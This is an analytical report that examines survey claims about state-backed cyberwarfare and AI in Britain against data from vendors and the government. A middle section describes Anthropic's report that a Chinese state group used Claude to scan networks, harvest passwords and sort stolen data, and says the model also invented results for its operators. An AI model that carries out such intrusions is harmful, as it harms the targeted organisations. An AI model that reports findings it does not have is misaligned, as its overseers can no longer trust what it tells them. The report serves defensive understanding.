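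Mandiant does not give the share of attacks that were espionage, either for Britain or for the wider region of Europe, the Middle East and Africa. It describes several intrusions in that region by an Iranian espionage group, which kept its access for several months to about two years before anyone noticed.

The three companies' percentages (4%, 15% and 16%) are therefore shares of different totals, so the gap between Microsoft and the others does not show that Microsoft's customers face less espionage. None of them can be compared with the NCSC's 75% for infrastructure incidents either.

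### Share of attacks and share of firms

A low share of attacks coming from states does not by itself contradict the press version of Armis's finding. The share of attacks that come from states can be low while the share of firms that have had at least one state attack is high, and the reverse is also possible.

Suppose 1,000 large firms suffer 10,000 attacks in a year, and states carry out 1,000 of them, or 10%. If states attack 500 firms twice each, they hit half the firms. If they attack 20 defence and energy companies 50 times each, they hit 2%. If they pick a firm at random for each attack, they hit about 63%.

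The relationship in this example is

share of firms = (attacks per firm × states' share of attacks) ÷ state attacks per targeted firm.

If firms face an average of ten attacks each and 10% of attacks are state-backed, the average is one state-backed attack per firm. That would mean 50% of firms were targeted if each target was attacked twice on average, or 2% if each was attacked fifty times. None of the three companies publishes the average number of state-backed attacks per targeted British firm, so nobody can calculate the share of firms targeted from their figures.

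The total number of attacks matters just as much. If the same 1,000 firms suffered 60 serious breaches in a year and states were behind 10% of them, at most six firms, or 0.6%, could have been victims of a state. The share can approach half only if the count includes minor events such as phishing emails.

In the government's survey, 6% of large companies experienced a cyber crime other than phishing. If each had one such crime and states were responsible for 15% of them, the proportion Verizon found among outside attackers, states would have harmed about 1% of large companies. This estimate is rough because it applies a worldwide percentage to a small British sample and ignores undetected intrusions. The true figure could be several times higher and still be far below 54%.

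An attack on a supplier can raise the share of firms that report a state-backed attack. Mandiant describes a suspected Chinese espionage group that broke into a provider of online software and used that access to enter an American legal organisation's systems. Someone counting attacks might record this as one operation, though it had at least two victims. An IT manager at the legal organisation could correctly report a state-backed attack, even if the provider was the original target.

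### Biases in the companies' data

Microsoft sees attacks on its own products and customers, so it knows less about a firm that uses another company's email. The number of security signals it processes has also grown, from more than 100 trillion a day at the time of the 2025 edition to more than 165 trillion in 2026. Better coverage could raise the number of state attacks it detects even if the real number stayed the same. It would affect a ranking of countries less, as long as coverage improved at a similar rate everywhere.

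State groups probably make up a higher proportion of Mandiant's cases than of the attacks an average British firm would encounter, because companies are more likely to pay for a specialist when an intrusion is serious or hard to explain, and espionage is often both. Verizon's strict definition could have the opposite effect, because an intrusion in which a spy reads email without leaving clear evidence may never count as a confirmed breach.

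All of the figures are too low because espionage often goes undetected for months. In Mandiant's cases, the median espionage intrusion went undetected for 122 days, compared with 14 days for intrusions of all kinds. An intrusion that began at the start of September 2025 and went undetected for 122 days would have been discovered around New Year, after Armis's survey had closed. The median also excludes espionage that nobody has found yet. In 34% of all Mandiant's cases, the victim first heard of the intrusion from an outside body such as the police or a security company.

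North Korean IT workers went undetected for a median of 122 days. They use false or stolen identities to get jobs at foreign companies and pass their earnings to the regime. The scheme fits the definition of a state-sponsored attack fairly well, but a manager who had unknowingly hired one of these workers might not think of it as an attack, let alone cyberwarfare.

All three companies sell security products or services, as Armis does, and outsiders cannot check most of their attributions. They have an interest in making threats look serious, but not particularly in blaming states, since fear of criminals sells security software just as well. Microsoft has also made statements that a company simply trying to frighten customers would probably have left out. It wrote in 2025 that most of the immediate attacks organisations face come from "opportunistic criminals looking to make a profit". Its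 2026 edition stresses AI but describes the volume of attacks that AI orchestrates as low (Microsoft, 2026).

### Whether the trend agrees with Armis

| Source | What it measures | Previous result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armis | UK respondents who called the threat imminent and had reported cyberwarfare | 47% (late 2024) | 54% (late 2025) |
| Microsoft | UK's place in Europe for state-backed activity | Probably behind Ukraine (2025 edition) | First (2026 edition) |
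| Mandiant | Espionage groups as a share of all groups it encountered | 8% (2024) | 16% (2025) |
| Verizon | Cases with an espionage motive | 17% (2025 edition) | 13% (2026 edition) |

Mandiant's figures support Armis most clearly and cover almost the same period. The number of groups Mandiant encountered fell slightly between 2024 and 2025, but the number of espionage groups roughly doubled, from about two dozen to 46. Some of the rise in espionage groups' share may still come from the drop in criminal groups' share, from 55% to 41%.

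In Verizon's reports, by contrast, espionage's share of breaches fell to 13%, after rising by 163% in the previous edition, from about 6.5% to 17%. These swings may partly reflect which cases Verizon received. The number of espionage cases could also have risen while their share fell, if criminal breaches grew faster.

On balance, Microsoft's evidence suggests an increase. The UK rose in the ranking, and teiss reported that Russian operations against NATO countries had grown by 25% in a year, though that was before most of the period covered by the 2026 edition.

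State-backed activity probably increased around the time of Armis's latest survey, but the evidence is mixed and little of it is specific to Britain. More activity would not necessarily mean that states attacked more firms. If Russian and Chinese groups doubled their attacks on the same ministries, defence companies and telecoms networks, Microsoft would record more activity, but the share of British firms attacked by a state would stay the same.

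## How state-backed attackers use AI

The second claim the press took from Armis's survey was that AI is escalating cyberwarfare. Williams reported that 48% of UK respondents, about 240 people, said an AI-generated or AI-led attack had affected their organisation in the past year. The other main questions on AI were about respondents' opinions.

| Statement | UK | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-generated or AI-led attack affected my organisation in the past 12 months | 48% | 54% |
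| AI-powered attacks pose a significant threat to my organisation | 80% | 79% |
| Generative AI is enabling smaller nations to become near-peer cyber threats | 68% | Not published |
| The weaponisation of AI will make cyber conflict more persistent | 69% | 68% |

The worldwide 54% in the first row is unrelated to the 54% of UK respondents who had reported cyberwarfare. "Near-peer" is a military term for a rival almost as strong as the leading powers. The last two statements are about world politics, which IT managers have no special knowledge of.

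Only the first row is about events, and its meaning depends on what respondents counted as "affected". If they included phishing emails written by a chatbot, 48% may be too low, because large companies receive phishing emails constantly. The figure is far too high if they counted only break-ins by an AI system, since only 3% of large companies in the government's survey had noticed a break-in by any method.

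Recent news may also have influenced the answers. Censuswide began the survey on 24 November 2025, eleven days after the AI company Anthropic announced that Chinese state hackers had used its model, Claude, to spy on organisations around the world. CyberScoop reported that the announcement drew a strong reaction in the security industry, and many respondents had probably just read about it.

### What a victim can see

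A language model removes the clumsy grammar from phishing emails, leaving prose that a competent person could have written. Software for detecting AI-written text is unreliable on short messages. Occasionally an attacker forgets to delete a chatbot's introductory sentence or a blank meant for the victim's name, which suggests the email was generated. Hundreds of emails that each mention the recipient's real projects would also suggest automation, but an employee who receives one cannot see the rest.

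A call made with a cloned voice leaves little evidence. Phone lines remove much of the detail in a voice, and few companies record internal calls, so the main evidence is the memory of the employee who took the call. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, paid out HK$200 million (about £20 million) after a video call with people who looked and sounded like senior colleagues. The employee discovered the fraud by checking with head office. Such a check proves that the real executive did not make the call, but not whether the caller used a cloned voice or did a good impression on a bad line.

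Malware is more useful as evidence of AI use because investigators can keep a copy. AI-written scripts often have thorough comments and unusually tidy formatting, and they sometimes refer to things that do not exist. The comments usually disappear when a programmer turns the script into a finished program. Honest programmers also use AI, and attackers copy their code, so these features show at most that AI helped write the code.

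Evidence of AI use is much clearer when malware contacts a language model while running. Ukraine's computer emergency team described such a program in July 2025, and Google later linked it to APT28, a hacking group in the GRU. The program prompted a publicly available model to write commands for collecting information and files, and investigators found those prompts in its code.

A victim's logs show which accounts and machines the attacker used, and when. Trying many routes at once for hours without a break is weak evidence of an AI agent, because ordinary scanning software has done that for decades. A better sign is a sensible response to an unexpected obstacle within seconds, though someone would have to study the logs closely to notice it. The best evidence is the attacker's instructions to the model and the model's replies, which are on the AI company's servers, or on the attacker's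 own computers if the attacker has downloaded the model.

Respondents who blamed AI could have been right, but they would usually have been guessing. "Don't know" would have been the most accurate answer for many of them, but Armis does not say whether Censuswide offered that option.

### The Chinese operation that used Claude

AI companies can read the conversations in which attackers misuse their models, so their reports are the best public evidence of how states use AI in cyberattacks. The most detailed account of a single operation is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and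 government agencies. Anthropic closed the accounts and notified the affected organisations but did not name them publicly.

The human operators chose the targets and built a system that connected Claude to hacking tools. Claude surveyed each target's network, picked out the systems that looked most valuable, and searched them for weaknesses, testing whether each could be exploited. After a person approved the next step, it gathered passwords and used them to reach further systems. It then sorted the data it found and identified what was worth stealing, and a person decided what to take. Claude kept records throughout so that another team could take over the access later.

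Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people stepped in at four to six decision points in each campaign. It did not explain how it measured the work. If it counted individual actions, a high share is unsurprising, because an agent can carry out thousands of routine steps between two human decisions. By that measure, ordinary scanning software would also have done most of the work in many older attacks. Anthropic also corrected its description of the AI's speed from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

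SC Media put the success rate of the attempts at roughly 10% to 17%, or three to five organisations, and noted that either good defences or the limits of AI could explain the low rate. Telling which would require knowing how often the same group succeeds without AI.

Claude also made things up. It claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The models available in late 2026 are much more capable, so the 2025 errors are a poor guide to what attackers can do now.

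The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised the report for its lack of transparency. He objected, in comments quoted by CyberScoop, that it contained no "indicators of compromise", traces such as internet addresses and file names that other companies can look for in their own networks. He also said the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things". SC Media pointed out that Anthropic had not explained how it identified the group as Chinese, and that no government agency had publicly confirmed the identification.

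The lack of traces is a serious weakness, because a British company could not use the report to check whether it had been a target. The familiar techniques are less of a problem for Anthropic's main claim that AI had carried out most of the steps. Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing how capable Claude was and in arguing that defenders need AI too, but it also admitted that spies had misused its product.

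Even if everything Anthropic reported is correct, this one operation had only about 30 targets worldwide. Armis's 48% would mean that AI-generated or AI-led attacks had affected 960 to 1,440 of the 2,000 to 3,000 large British employers estimated earlier. If those attacks happened, most of them must have been much simpler than the operation Anthropic described.

### What Google, OpenAI and Microsoft reported in 2026

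In February 2026 Google's threat researchers described how groups working for China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had used its Gemini model in late 2025. The groups mostly used it to do familiar work faster. A North Korean group, for example, researched defence and cybersecurity companies and their technical jobs, which helps in writing convincing fake messages from recruiters. Google had not seen any of these groups gain an ability that fundamentally changed the threat.

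Google's next report, in May, was more worrying. Another North Korean group had used thousands of repetitive AI prompts to analyse known software flaws and test ways of exploiting them, which would be hard to do by hand on that scale. Google also described the first zero-day exploit that it believed someone had developed with AI. Such an exploit attacks a flaw for which the software's maker has not yet issued a fix. Part of Google's evidence that AI was involved was the code, which had textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. The attackers in this case were criminals, and Google thought it might have stopped them before they could use the exploit widely.

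OpenAI's most detailed case linked to a state in early 2026 concerned propaganda. A ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Armis's 2022 definition of cyberwarfare would cover this campaign, but there would have been no intrusion for a company's IT department to detect.

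Microsoft reported in March that North Korean IT workers were using AI to invent identities, write job applications and do the work once a company had hired them. In its annual report in October, Microsoft still described the volume of attacks orchestrated by AI as low.

Mandiant's assessment is the most useful for judging the 48%, because it covers 2025 and is based on investigations inside victims' networks. Its investigators did not regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches. They found that most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human mistakes and badly protected systems. AI may have helped with many of the phishing emails and scripts behind those intrusions, but that would not mean AI led the attacks.

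### More capable models after the survey

AI became much better at hacking in the year after Armis's survey. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It gave the model only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, so that they could use it to secure their software.

Finding a flaw in a program is a different skill from building an exploit, which is a working method of using that flaw to steal data or take control. Many flaws never lead to an exploit. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's Mythos Preview produced a working exploit 181 times, while the company's previous model did so twice in several hundred attempts.

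The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and found that AI models' ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The jump in exploitation is dangerous on its own because companies often take weeks to install a fix after its release, and a model that can quickly turn a known flaw into a working attack makes that delay much riskier.

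The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, has since run a more realistic test. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which the institute designed with the NCSC. Unlike earlier simulations, it contained no deliberate weakness for the models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, succeeded in all twelve attempts, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, another model released in the second half of 2026, failed every time. The fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful attempt cost $168.

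The simulated network was smaller than most company networks and had no security staff watching for intruders. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, and the institute had switched off the models' usual safeguards. The test therefore shows that a model can move through a fairly well-protected network, but not that it can do so undetected.

The NCSC responded on 1 December with a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies, the agency thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet its basic standards. It expected that defenders could detect such attacks. It also said that downloadable models, which attackers can run without a company monitoring them, would probably reach a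 similar level during 2027.

### The NCSC's forecasts for 2028

In a 2025 assessment of AI, the NCSC explained the fixed scale it uses for its forecasts. "Likely" means a probability of about 55% to 75%, and "highly likely" means about 80% to 90%.

| Date of forecast | What the NCSC expects by 2028 | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Attackers use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale across critical national infrastructure | Likely |
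| November 2026 | Attackers use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure | Highly likely |
| November 2026 | China, Russia and other states routinely use AI in cyber operations | Highly likely |

The June forecast comes from Richard Horne's lecture, and the table follows RUSI's wording. Computer Weekly left out the uncertainty and wrote that hackers "will use" AI in this way. The November forecasts accompanied the NCSC's annual review and its assessment *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which draws on classified intelligence and public sources.

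The NCSC's June and November forecasts describe different events, so the change between them is not simply a rise in confidence. The June forecast requires large-scale attacks, while a single ransomware attack would fulfil the first November forecast. The ransomware forecast is also mainly about crime. *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* (Poireault, 2026) attributes the expected attacks to "financially motivated hackers".

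The forecast about states may already be nearly true, depending on what "routinely" means, since Google found groups from four countries using AI for everyday tasks in late 2025. According to Constantin, the NCSC considers China the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure and thinks it "highly likely" that China intends to do so.

These forecasts are less dramatic than Armis's foreword, which describes "agentic swarms" that break into networks without human involvement. O'Sullivan (2026), in *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*, reported that the NCSC expects attackers to use AI mainly to speed up and expand what they already do. The agency does not expect them to hand most attacks over entirely to autonomous systems.

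### Armis Labs' predictions for 2026

Armis made two numerical predictions about AI in its report but gave no method for either. In the foreword, Izrael wrote that autonomous agents "could" discover and weaponize 15% of the zero-day exploits observed in 2026 before human researchers catalogue the flaws. Elsewhere in the report, Armis's researchers predicted a 300% increase in "CEO-Clone" attacks, in which a fraudster imitates an executive's voice or face.

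The first prediction at least refers to something other organisations count. Google counted 90 zero-day flaws that attackers exploited in 2025. At the same rate in 2026, 15% would be 13 or 14 flaws. For each one, investigators would have to establish that an autonomous agent had found the flaw and written the exploit, rather than a person using AI as an assistant. The criminals' exploit that Google described in May would probably not qualify, because Google concluded only that AI had helped to develop it.

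The NCSC's findings also count against the prediction. In November 2026 it examined incidents in which attackers had used AI agents and found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). AI did find a great many unknown flaws in 2026, but many were found by software makers and researchers trying to fix them. The prediction has little support so far, though nobody can rule out exploits that states have kept secret.

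The prediction about cloned executives cannot be tested, because Armis does not say how many such attacks there were in 2025. A 300% increase could mean a rise from 5 cases to 20 or from 5,000 to 20,000. The British government's survey groups all kinds of impersonation together and has no question about cloned voices, so its next edition will not show whether the prediction came true. Armis also writes that one in four mid-level managers fell for an AI-generated video of their supposed boss. It attributes this to "cyber threat intelligence data" but does not say who the managers were or whether the videos were part of a training exercise.

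The foreword also says that, according to telemetry, the average time to compromise a system falls "from hours to seconds" when attackers use AI agents. The fastest model in the Zero Energy test took more than five hours. The two figures may measure different things, because breaking into one badly protected machine is much quicker than working through a whole network. Without a definition of "compromise", it is hard to tell from Armis's figure how long a company would have to respond.

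### Whether AI makes attacks faster

Several independent sources provide strong evidence that AI speeds up attacks. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint statement on the subject. Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), a law firm's summary of the statement, says the agencies had already observed AI making intrusions more efficient. In November the NCSC found that attackers with AI agents worked more quickly and searched more thoroughly than those without. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts further gains in speed and efficiency, but says AI is unlikely to change what attackers want.

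However, speed matters less to a spy than to a ransomware gang, because a spy may want to read a company's email for years, while the gang benefits from finishing before anyone can react. The NCSC found that the AI agents attackers currently use are "noisy", meaning they generate a lot of activity and are easy to detect. Michael Freeman, Armis's head of threat intelligence, says, plausibly, that states deal with this by automating the early scanning, which is noisy anyway, and leaving the final stage to people who can stay hidden. The Chinese group that used Claude also gave AI much of the later work, and Anthropic detected the operation.

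### Whether AI makes attacks more numerous

The evidence on the number of attacks is weaker and very recent. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that by September 2026 software makers were issuing fixes at record rates because of the flaws AI was finding, but attacks had not risen comparably. It added that at the start of November, experts had still not observed a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws.

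Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, affecting organisations in several sectors. Martin reports that the NCSC attributed the rise largely to hacking software that anyone can obtain, combined with cheap AI models. The FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one of these tools. The NCSC published no figures and did not say how many of the attackers worked for states.

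More AI-assisted attacks do not necessarily mean more attacks overall, because existing attackers may have started using AI. The Information Commissioner's Office recorded more cyber incidents between July and September than in any previous quarter, but its records do not show whether AI was involved. AI has probably begun to raise the total because it makes each attempt take less effort, but there are no figures yet to confirm it.

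This evidence does not support the survey's 48% figure, which covers the year to late 2025. The marked rise that the NCSC reported began about nine months after Censuswide finished the survey. Respondents who expected AI to become a bigger problem were right, but that does not mean half of their organisations had already been attacked with AI.

### Whether AI helps weaker states

Among UK respondents, 68% agreed that generative AI is turning smaller nations into near-peer threats, but this claim has the least evidence behind it. The state-backed groups in the reports from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft came mainly from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which all had capable hackers long before generative AI. North Korea, a small, poor country, became a serious threat without it, so the change respondents described does not depend on AI.

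AI will probably help newcomers. In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC judged it highly likely that AI-enabled tools would let a wider range of states and other groups break into systems. The models in the Zero Energy test cost $168 for a successful attempt, which any government could afford. A state with few skilled hackers gains more from such a model than one that already has thousands.

But a near-peer would need much more than the ability to break in. China and Russia also have analysts who know which data to steal, hidden networks for launching attacks, and experience of keeping access for years without discovery. The Zero Energy test did not measure whether a model could avoid detection. The NCSC found that the tools behind the recent rise gave attackers "no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could already get. The tools made existing methods cheaper and quicker. That would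 let a weaker state attack more organisations, but it would not make that state as dangerous as China.

Lower costs are also the best reason to agree with the 69% who expected cyber conflict to become more persistent. A government that can afford to attack continuously has less reason to stop between crises. It will take several years to see whether more governments attack continuously, and the Zero Energy results are only days old.

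## Expertise and budget for AI defences

TechRadar's third claim was that many firms lack the expertise and budget to run AI-powered defences. SecurityBrief UK reported that 45% of UK respondents, about 225 people, said their organisation lacked the expertise to implement and manage AI-powered security tools. In response to another question, 46% said their organisation lacked the budget and resources to invest in such tools. Depending on how much the two groups overlap, between 46% and 91% of respondents reported at least one of these shortages.

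Both answers involve some judgement. The statement did not name a product or a price, so respondents had to judge their budget against whatever they wanted to buy. It also combined "budget and resources", so someone whose company had money but no spare staff could agree with it.

The worldwide figures in Armis (2026) are higher than the UK ones, at 55% for expertise and 54% for budget. Without the UK respondents, they would be about 59% and 57%, so British companies seem somewhat better off than those in the other five countries. The table compares the worldwide answers with those in Armis (2025).

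| Respondents worldwide who said their organisation... | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Lacked the expertise to implement and manage AI-powered security tools | 50% | 55% |
| Lacked the budget and resources to invest in them | 49% | 54% |
| Had measures to detect and counter AI-powered attacks | 77% | 82% |
| Had invested more in AI-enhanced security tools than in previous years | Not given | 78% |
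| Was deploying AI-powered security tools | 46% | 49% |

With samples of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than about 3 points. So the 5-point rises probably reflect real changes in how people answered, but the 3-point rise in deployment may not.

### How the answers fit together

Many respondents must have given answers that seem to conflict. The 82% who had measures against AI attacks and the 55% who lacked expertise add up to 137%, so at least 37% of respondents reported both. By the same arithmetic, at least 32% had raised their spending on AI tools but still lacked the budget for them. Among technology companies, 86% had spent more and 58% lacked the expertise, so at least 44% reported both.

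Part of the explanation is that "measures" is a broad word. Censuswide also asked how organisations were responding to more sophisticated attacks, particularly those using AI, and let respondents choose several answers. The most common was multi-factor authentication (54%), which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. Strong password policies and staff training each got 50%. A company with these protections could reasonably say it had measures against AI attacks, because a second log-in check works just as well whether a person or a chatbot wrote the phishing email. At least a third of all respondents claimed to have measures against AI attacks but did not say they were deploying AI tools.

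A company's spending on AI tools can also rise and still be too low. If it doubles its budget from £50,000 to £100,000, it still cannot afford a £300,000 system. Buying tools can make a shortage of expertise worse, because someone has to set up each one and check its results. Armis's statement was about managing the tools "effectively", so a company that already owned one could still agree with it.

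The way Censuswide asked the questions probably affected the answers too. When respondents chose the gaps in their security operations from a list, only 22% picked an insufficient budget to scale up those operations, down from 24% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share who agreed that their organisation lacked the budget for AI tools rose from 49% to 54%. A company can have enough money for security in general but not for AI. In the US, for example, 83% said their organisation had allocated enough for its cybersecurity programmes. But some respondents may have agreed with the statement about AI tools just because it was put to them, so the 46% probably overstates how many British companies see money as a main obstacle.

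The shortage of expertise has better outside support. PwC (2025), a consultancy, surveyed 3,887 business and technology executives in 72 countries about the difficulties of using AI for cyber defence. The two most common answers were a lack of knowledge about how to apply AI (50%) and a lack of relevant skills (41%). PwC sells advice on this subject, and its respondents were describing their own organisations, so the survey shares some of the weaknesses of Armis's.

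### Confidence and readiness

Respondents were much more positive about their defences in general. In the UK, 81% were confident their organisation could detect and respond to a coordinated cyberattack. Worldwide, 79% said they were prepared for a cyberwarfare attack and 76% said they were ready for an AI-driven threat. Yet 39% in the UK and 50% worldwide said their organisation had still not adequately secured its systems after an earlier attack.

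The answers about response times are hard to take literally. Worldwide, 53% of respondents said their organisation typically detects and responds to a significant attack before it happens, up from 42% a year earlier. This includes 17% who said they predict attacks weeks or months in advance. Some may have meant they notice preparations, such as an outsider scanning the network. But the median intrusion that Mandiant investigated in 2025 had gone undetected for 14 days, and few companies can routinely stop serious attacks before they happen.

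Armis's analysts suspect that security leaders mistake passing an audit for being able to stop an attacker. They also think leaders may underestimate simple tasks such as patching (installing software makers' fixes) and overestimate their ability to handle complex ones, such as defending against a state's use of AI. If respondents generally exaggerate how ready they are, the 45% who admitted to a lack of expertise are easier to believe, because they had little to gain from saying so, although it might help them get a larger training budget.

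### What the tools do

AI-powered security tools do different jobs, and each job leaves different work for a company's staff. In the 2025 survey, 94% of respondents wished they had at least one such tool, and the most popular choice was software that detects anomalies (43%). As evidence that AI was already working, Armis said in the same report that AI had helped the US Treasury recover $1 billion. But that money came from improper payments, and recovering those is a different problem from finding an intruder in a network.

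**Spotting unusual behaviour.** The software records log-ins, file transfers and network connections, and over some weeks it builds a statistical picture of what is normal for each user and device. It then scores new activity by how far it departs from the norm and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. For example, an accountant's login used at 3am to download thousands of engineering drawings would score highly. This method can catch a spy who uses a stolen password and no malware. It works less well if the spy was already in the network while the software was learning what was normal.

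The main difficulty is that intrusions are rare. Suppose a company has 10,000 log-ins a day and one of them is an intruder's. A tool that catches 99% of intruders and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary log-ins will raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. Staff have to set the threshold for flagging a log-in, update the software to reflect legitimate changes such as a new overseas office, and investigate what it flags.

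IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, a study of 600 organisations that had suffered breaches, gives some idea of the benefit of AI defences. Organisations that used AI and automation extensively in security found and contained their breaches 80 days sooner than those that used none, and their breaches cost $1.9 million less on average. The study was observational, and companies that can afford such tools probably also have more and better security staff, which would shorten a breach anyway.

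A language model can do much of the routine work that follows an alert. It can look up who owns the machine, check whether the internet address appears in reports of earlier attacks, and review what the account did in the previous hours. It then writes a summary and either closes the alert or passes it to a person. Staff must still decide whether to disconnect a machine that the business depends on, and must recheck some of the closed alerts, because a wrongly closed one could leave a real intruder undetected. Attackers may also try to deceive the model, and Armis's researchers list manipulation of defensive AI among the emerging threats.

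In 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, tested this with 148 analysts, who investigated two simulated incidents with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant finished 45% to 61% faster and were 22% to 29% more accurate. The study used a product from Dropzone AI, which had a commercial interest in the result, and two prepared incidents are much tidier than a normal day's alerts. Still, the study compared people doing the same task with and without the tool, so it is better evidence of cause and effect than IBM's.

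To find flaws in code, the model reads a program and picks out places where something might go wrong, such as where the program accepts data without checking its length. It then writes an input that should trigger the flaw and tests it on an isolated copy of the program. A crash or data leak suggests the flaw is real. Staff have to confirm the result, remove duplicates and judge whether an attacker could reach the flaw in practice.

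Martin reported that the British government expanded Project DROMOS, planned as a four-week pilot of frontier AI models, to live government networks, where the project found "hundreds of potential security issues", some of them critical. How much work this creates for staff depends on how many of the issues turn out to be real.

After finding a flaw, the model can write a proposed fix. It then rebuilds the program, checks that the input that exposed the flaw no longer triggers it, and runs the program's existing tests to see whether anything else has broken. A programmer should still review the change, because tests cover only what somebody thought to test.

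DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested how well AI systems could find and fix software flaws in the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that worked without human help, and the organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source software for them to find. Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and fixed 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws already in the software and produced fixes for 11. Models have improved a lot since then, so current systems should do better.

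The last two jobs are mainly useful to organisations that write software. A British manufacturer that buys nearly all of its programs usually can't change their code and has to wait for the vendor to issue a fix. The expertise it lacks is more likely to be in setting up detection tools and investigating what they find.

### Official evidence on skills

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its latest study of cyber skills in the labour market on 29 September 2026. Ipsos interviewed the person responsible for security at 982 businesses, as well as charities and public bodies, between August and October 2025. Heaton (2026) reports in *Nine basic security tasks* that 57% of the businesses were not confident about carrying out at least one of nine basic tasks, up from 49% the year before.

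| Task | Businesses not confident |
|---|---|
| Detecting and removing malware | 38% |
| Storing or transferring personal data securely | 31% |
| Restricting which software runs on devices | 28% |
| Setting up a firewall, which filters network traffic | 26% |
| Choosing secure settings | 15% |
| Setting up automatic updates | 11% |
| Setting up new user accounts securely | 10% |
| Controlling who has administrator rights | 9% |
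| Creating backups | 7% |

Among large businesses, the share not confident about at least one task was only 24%. This is compatible with Armis's 45%. Running an AI detection system is harder than setting up a firewall, so more companies are likely to struggle with it. The official figure also includes smaller companies than Armis's does.

The official figure measures respondents' confidence, not their ability. The researchers thought that the rise to 57% might reflect greater awareness. Their interviewees said that the attacks on Marks and Spencer, the Co-op, Harrods and Jaguar Land Rover had brought security to the attention of boards, and companies that examine their security more closely may become less confident. More of Armis's respondents may likewise be discovering what they do not know as they try AI tools, so the worldwide rise from 50% to 55% need not mean that their skills got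 worse.

Outsourcing fills some of the gap in expertise. Heaton reports that 35% of businesses outsource part of their security, though only 29% of those outsource all nine basic areas. However, 47% of those responsible for security were not confident about dealing with a breach and had not outsourced that work. An AI tool that raises an alert is of limited use to their companies, which may not know how to respond.

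The previous edition, *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* (2025), estimated that about 143,000 people worked in cyber security roles in the UK and put the workforce gap at about 3,800, less than 3% of that number. The national shortage of security staff is therefore smaller than Armis's 45% might suggest. Companies are more likely to have staff who lack a particular skill, which training could address.

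The nearest official figures on the use of AI for security cover companies that sell security. According to a blog analysis of the 2025 edition, also called *Cyber Security Skills in the UK Labour Market 2025*, 53% of cyber security businesses used AI in their daily work and 65% expected demand for AI skills to rise. DSIT's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026) describes rapid growth among firms that use AI to identify vulnerabilities. Specialist suppliers presumably adopt such tools earlier than their customers, so if only about half of them used AI every day, Armis's worldwide figure of 49% for large organisations deploying AI security tools looks rather high. However, the two figures are from different years, and "deploying" could include an AI feature that came with an existing product.

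### What firms should pay for first

In its 2025 report, Armis called AI-powered defence "the only way to counter AI-driven threats". A year later, it accepted that multi-factor authentication and password policies are necessary, but argued that they are no longer sufficient against attackers who move at machine speed. Nadir Izrael made the same argument about speed in remarks quoted by Infosecurity Magazine.

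The NCSC emphasised older problems when it published its annual review in November 2026. Richard Horne said that organisations had "got away with doing tech on the cheap", by which he meant keeping unsupported systems and delaying upgrades to save money. *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* (Woollacott, 2026) quoted his warning of an unprecedented rise in incidents, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers can now exploit weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long. *Cyber chief* (2026), an NCSC news release about the review, called for urgent investment in resilience, the ability to withstand an attack and recover from it.

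The NCSC's *Why ‘building strong foundations’ has never mattered more* (2026), a chapter of the review, describes the fundamentals as still the best way to repel many commodity attacks, which rely on widely available tools. Horne returned to the subject in December, when he said he wanted large firms to have a plan for renewing their technology "by Monday lunch", as reported in *NCSC head warns AI is exposing years of underinvestment in technology* (Ingham, 2026).

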